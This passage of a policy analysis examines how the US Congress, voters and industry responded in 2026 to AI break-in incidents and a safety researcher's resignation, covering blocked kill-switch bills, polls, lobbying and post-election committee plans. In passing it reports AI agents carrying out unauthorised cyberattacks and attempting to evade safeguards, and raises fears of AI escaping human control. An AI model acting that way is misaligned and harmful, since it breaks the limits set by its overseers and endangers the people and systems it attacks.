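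On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a quicker procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused, arguing that another study could cause more delay. The other senators never had to vote, so the result doesn't show how many of them agreed with Paul, although Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) makes it sound like a decision by the whole Senate.

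Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had the same experience two weeks later with his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Warner's office said that Cruz had objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Cruz had said he wanted AI safety legislation himself, so objecting to one bill doesn't prove that a senator thinks the risk is imaginary.

### Why the window closed

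The politics were unfavourable to action from the start. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Johnson said that the industry's warnings were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The House was in recess the week Coxon resigned and, after a short return, was due to leave again until after the election. On 16 September, about a week after the resignation, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterms as "essentially shut".

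The White House preferred voluntary measures. In August, it outlined a voluntary security framework to a few technology companies, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked it to publish the details. Jeffries later called the president's voluntary safety pact with the industry "entirely unenforceable". In Kingdon's terms, such a pact can help close a policy window even if it changes little, because officials can say they have responded.

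Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, disagreed with the president and rejected the word "hoax," but he thought regulation should begin with the industry. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard. Even if the president had supported a law, it would have been hard to write a bill that satisfied both senators.

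Warner had predicted the outcome. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Solender also notes that bipartisan laws tend to follow crises, citing the 2022 gun safety law, which Congress passed a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. By contrast, the AI break-ins had no victims whom the public knew by name.

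In the Senate's last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs. Voters were complaining about those costs.

California's legislature did not face these obstacles, and LaCasse reports that the state enacted two AI safety laws at around the same time, one on independent organisations to assess the most advanced models and one on a register of AI auditors. Neither requires a shutdown switch, which was part of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed two years earlier. Bills usually take months to pass through a state legislature, so the July disclosures may have helped these two pass but probably didn't prompt them.

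### Whether voters moved too

The share of Americans who think AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives didn't rise after the incidents. Quinnipiac polls put it at 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026. The September poll followed the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and the warnings from chief executives. With samples of about 1,400, the size of the March poll, a change of around four points could easily be due to chance. The true share may therefore have risen or fallen slightly since March, but another 11-point jump is very unlikely.

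The big increase came before the incidents. Over the same eleven months, Americans also became much more likely to tell Quinnipiac that AI would reduce job opportunities. Worry about jobs therefore seems a more likely cause of the increase than fear of losing control, though the two trends could share a cause, such as distrust of AI companies.

Annenberg's two 2026 surveys are less useful for this purpose because the second, conducted in June and July, could have captured at most the first days of the reaction. They do show that opinion wasn't already getting worse, since the share of people expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed between them.

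These results don't prove that the incidents left the fear of losing control unchanged. Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, and a person can find a chatbot useful for recipes while becoming more afraid of what AI agents might do. There is no earlier figure to compare with the 73% who were concerned about human survival in September. YouGov's question about the end of the human race would be a better test, with the April result as the starting point. YouGov's later finding that liberals had become more concerned compares 2026 with 2023, so it can't show how much of the rise followed the break-ins.

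Other long-running polls stopped too early. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, cites Pew's finding that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June, up from 37% in 2021. Mesa also cites NBC's Election Day poll, in which 57% of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. That is close to Quinnipiac's figures, but NBC asked about society and polled only people who voted.

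Politicians' public statements seem to have changed more than voters' poll answers. This doesn't show that politicians became more worried than voters, because statements indicate attention and poll answers indicate opinion. Voters were also already worried, while more than a quarter of Congress had said almost nothing. A member who had worried privately for years but first posted about it in September would appear newly worried.

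Members of Congress also hear from an unrepresentative selection of voters. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told Politico that AI was consistently one of the top issues for voters he talked to at home, "if not the top issue". Polls don't show it ranking that high nationally. People who approach a congressman known for his interest in AI are more likely than most to want to talk about it, so he may well overestimate how many voters share that interest.

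The LessWrong post offers a cheap way to measure the change in Congress. Its code and quotes are public, and running the code costs an estimated $300. A researcher could collect members' statements from before 21 July, between that date and Coxon's resignation, and after the resignation, then have the same model score all three sets with the dates removed. Averaging over hundreds of members would reduce the effect of noise in individual scores.

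### Incidents, resignation or lobbying

The order of events suggests that the resignation had a larger immediate effect than the break-ins. Politicians had known about the break-ins for seven weeks when Coxon resigned. Hawley wrote to OpenAI only after the resignation, though his 16 questions were about the company's July break-in. Blumenthal's letter that week was about reports that OpenAI's agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards.

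The resignation may have given members a reason to speak, with the incidents as concrete examples to cite. Earlier warnings from AI company employees, made without any break-ins to illustrate them, had drawn a narrower response, and the break-ins alone had drawn mostly letters from Democrats. But these are very few cases to compare, and the election was also approaching, so Democrats needed campaign issues more in September than in July.

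The resignation's effect doesn't fit well with Birkland's theory, which emphasises harm. One explanation is that a person is easier to understand than a cyberattack. State legislators in Schiff and Schiff's experiment took at least as much interest in stories as in expert information, and Coxon's departure was a simple story about someone who gave up a job over a danger. But the new reports about OpenAI's agents appeared at about the same time, so the effect can't be attributed to the resignation alone.

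The effect of company lobbying is even harder to separate. On 9 September, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published a plan that included mandatory national requirements. Rozen's account of lawmakers' reactions appeared the next day. Members may have been responding to Coxon, OpenAI, or both.

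The companies' requests probably made it easier for members to support regulation without seeming hostile to business. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation in this way. But opponents also used the requests to argue against regulation. Johnson replied that companies that wanted to slow down should do so themselves. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt it, and treated the warnings as a conspiracy.

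Not all of the industry's money supported strict rules. Mesa reports that political groups linked to the AI industry put $79 million into 68 congressional races. One of these groups, Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, backed candidates who wanted light rules and a single national standard. That may be consistent with OpenAI's emails, since a national law that overrides state laws could satisfy both aims, but it gives members a reason to ask what kind of law the company wants.

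Donations may also discourage politicians from repeating a warning. A member of Jeffries' staff built an AI program that drafted political advice. A memo it produced in September recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and advised against echoing Coxon's concerns, because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said that he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the memo isn't evidence of his reasoning.

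### After the election

The Democratic victories in November may have opened another policy window by changing who controls Congress. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, published a letter asking the party's two potential Senate leaders to have a plan for AI from their first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI and wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, to keep the systems from advancing "beyond our ability to control them".

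Loss of control is one of many issues in Hickenlooper's letter, which also mentions young people's careers, energy bills, farmers' water, inequality, war and terrorism. He hopes a committee would help make Democrats the party Americans trust on AI. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set rules quickly.

House Democrats had been preparing a similar committee since September, in an effort led by Foster and Lieu. The committee would be able to compel witnesses to testify. Jeffries was reportedly open to it, but LaCasse notes that Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might resist giving up some of their jurisdiction. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues for a single committee with members from both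 chambers because of the danger from AI that automates AI research.

In September, Kennedy turned down Paul's offer of a committee because he expected it to cause delay, while Democrats who support a select committee want it to give AI constant attention. A committee can speed up legislation or take its place, depending on whether its members have a bill to work towards.

Passing a law will still be difficult. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could also veto the bill. Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), he is hopeful that senators are "beginning to wake up" but unsure whether they will do so fast enough.

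Loss of control also competes with other AI stories for political attention. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised. As of 24 November, its newest entries were about Nvidia's compliance with chip export controls and Jensen Huang's return as the company's chief executive. Members of both parties were demanding answers from Nvidia, and Huang faced a Senate hearing in early December. By contrast, the AI companies' chief executives had not had to answer the House Democrats' questions about rogue agents under oath before the election.

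The break-ins were still drawing attention on 4 December, when Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) linked unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models to fears that AI could evade human control altogether. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, so Casar and his colleagues will no longer need a Republican Speaker's permission to hold the hearings they asked for in August.
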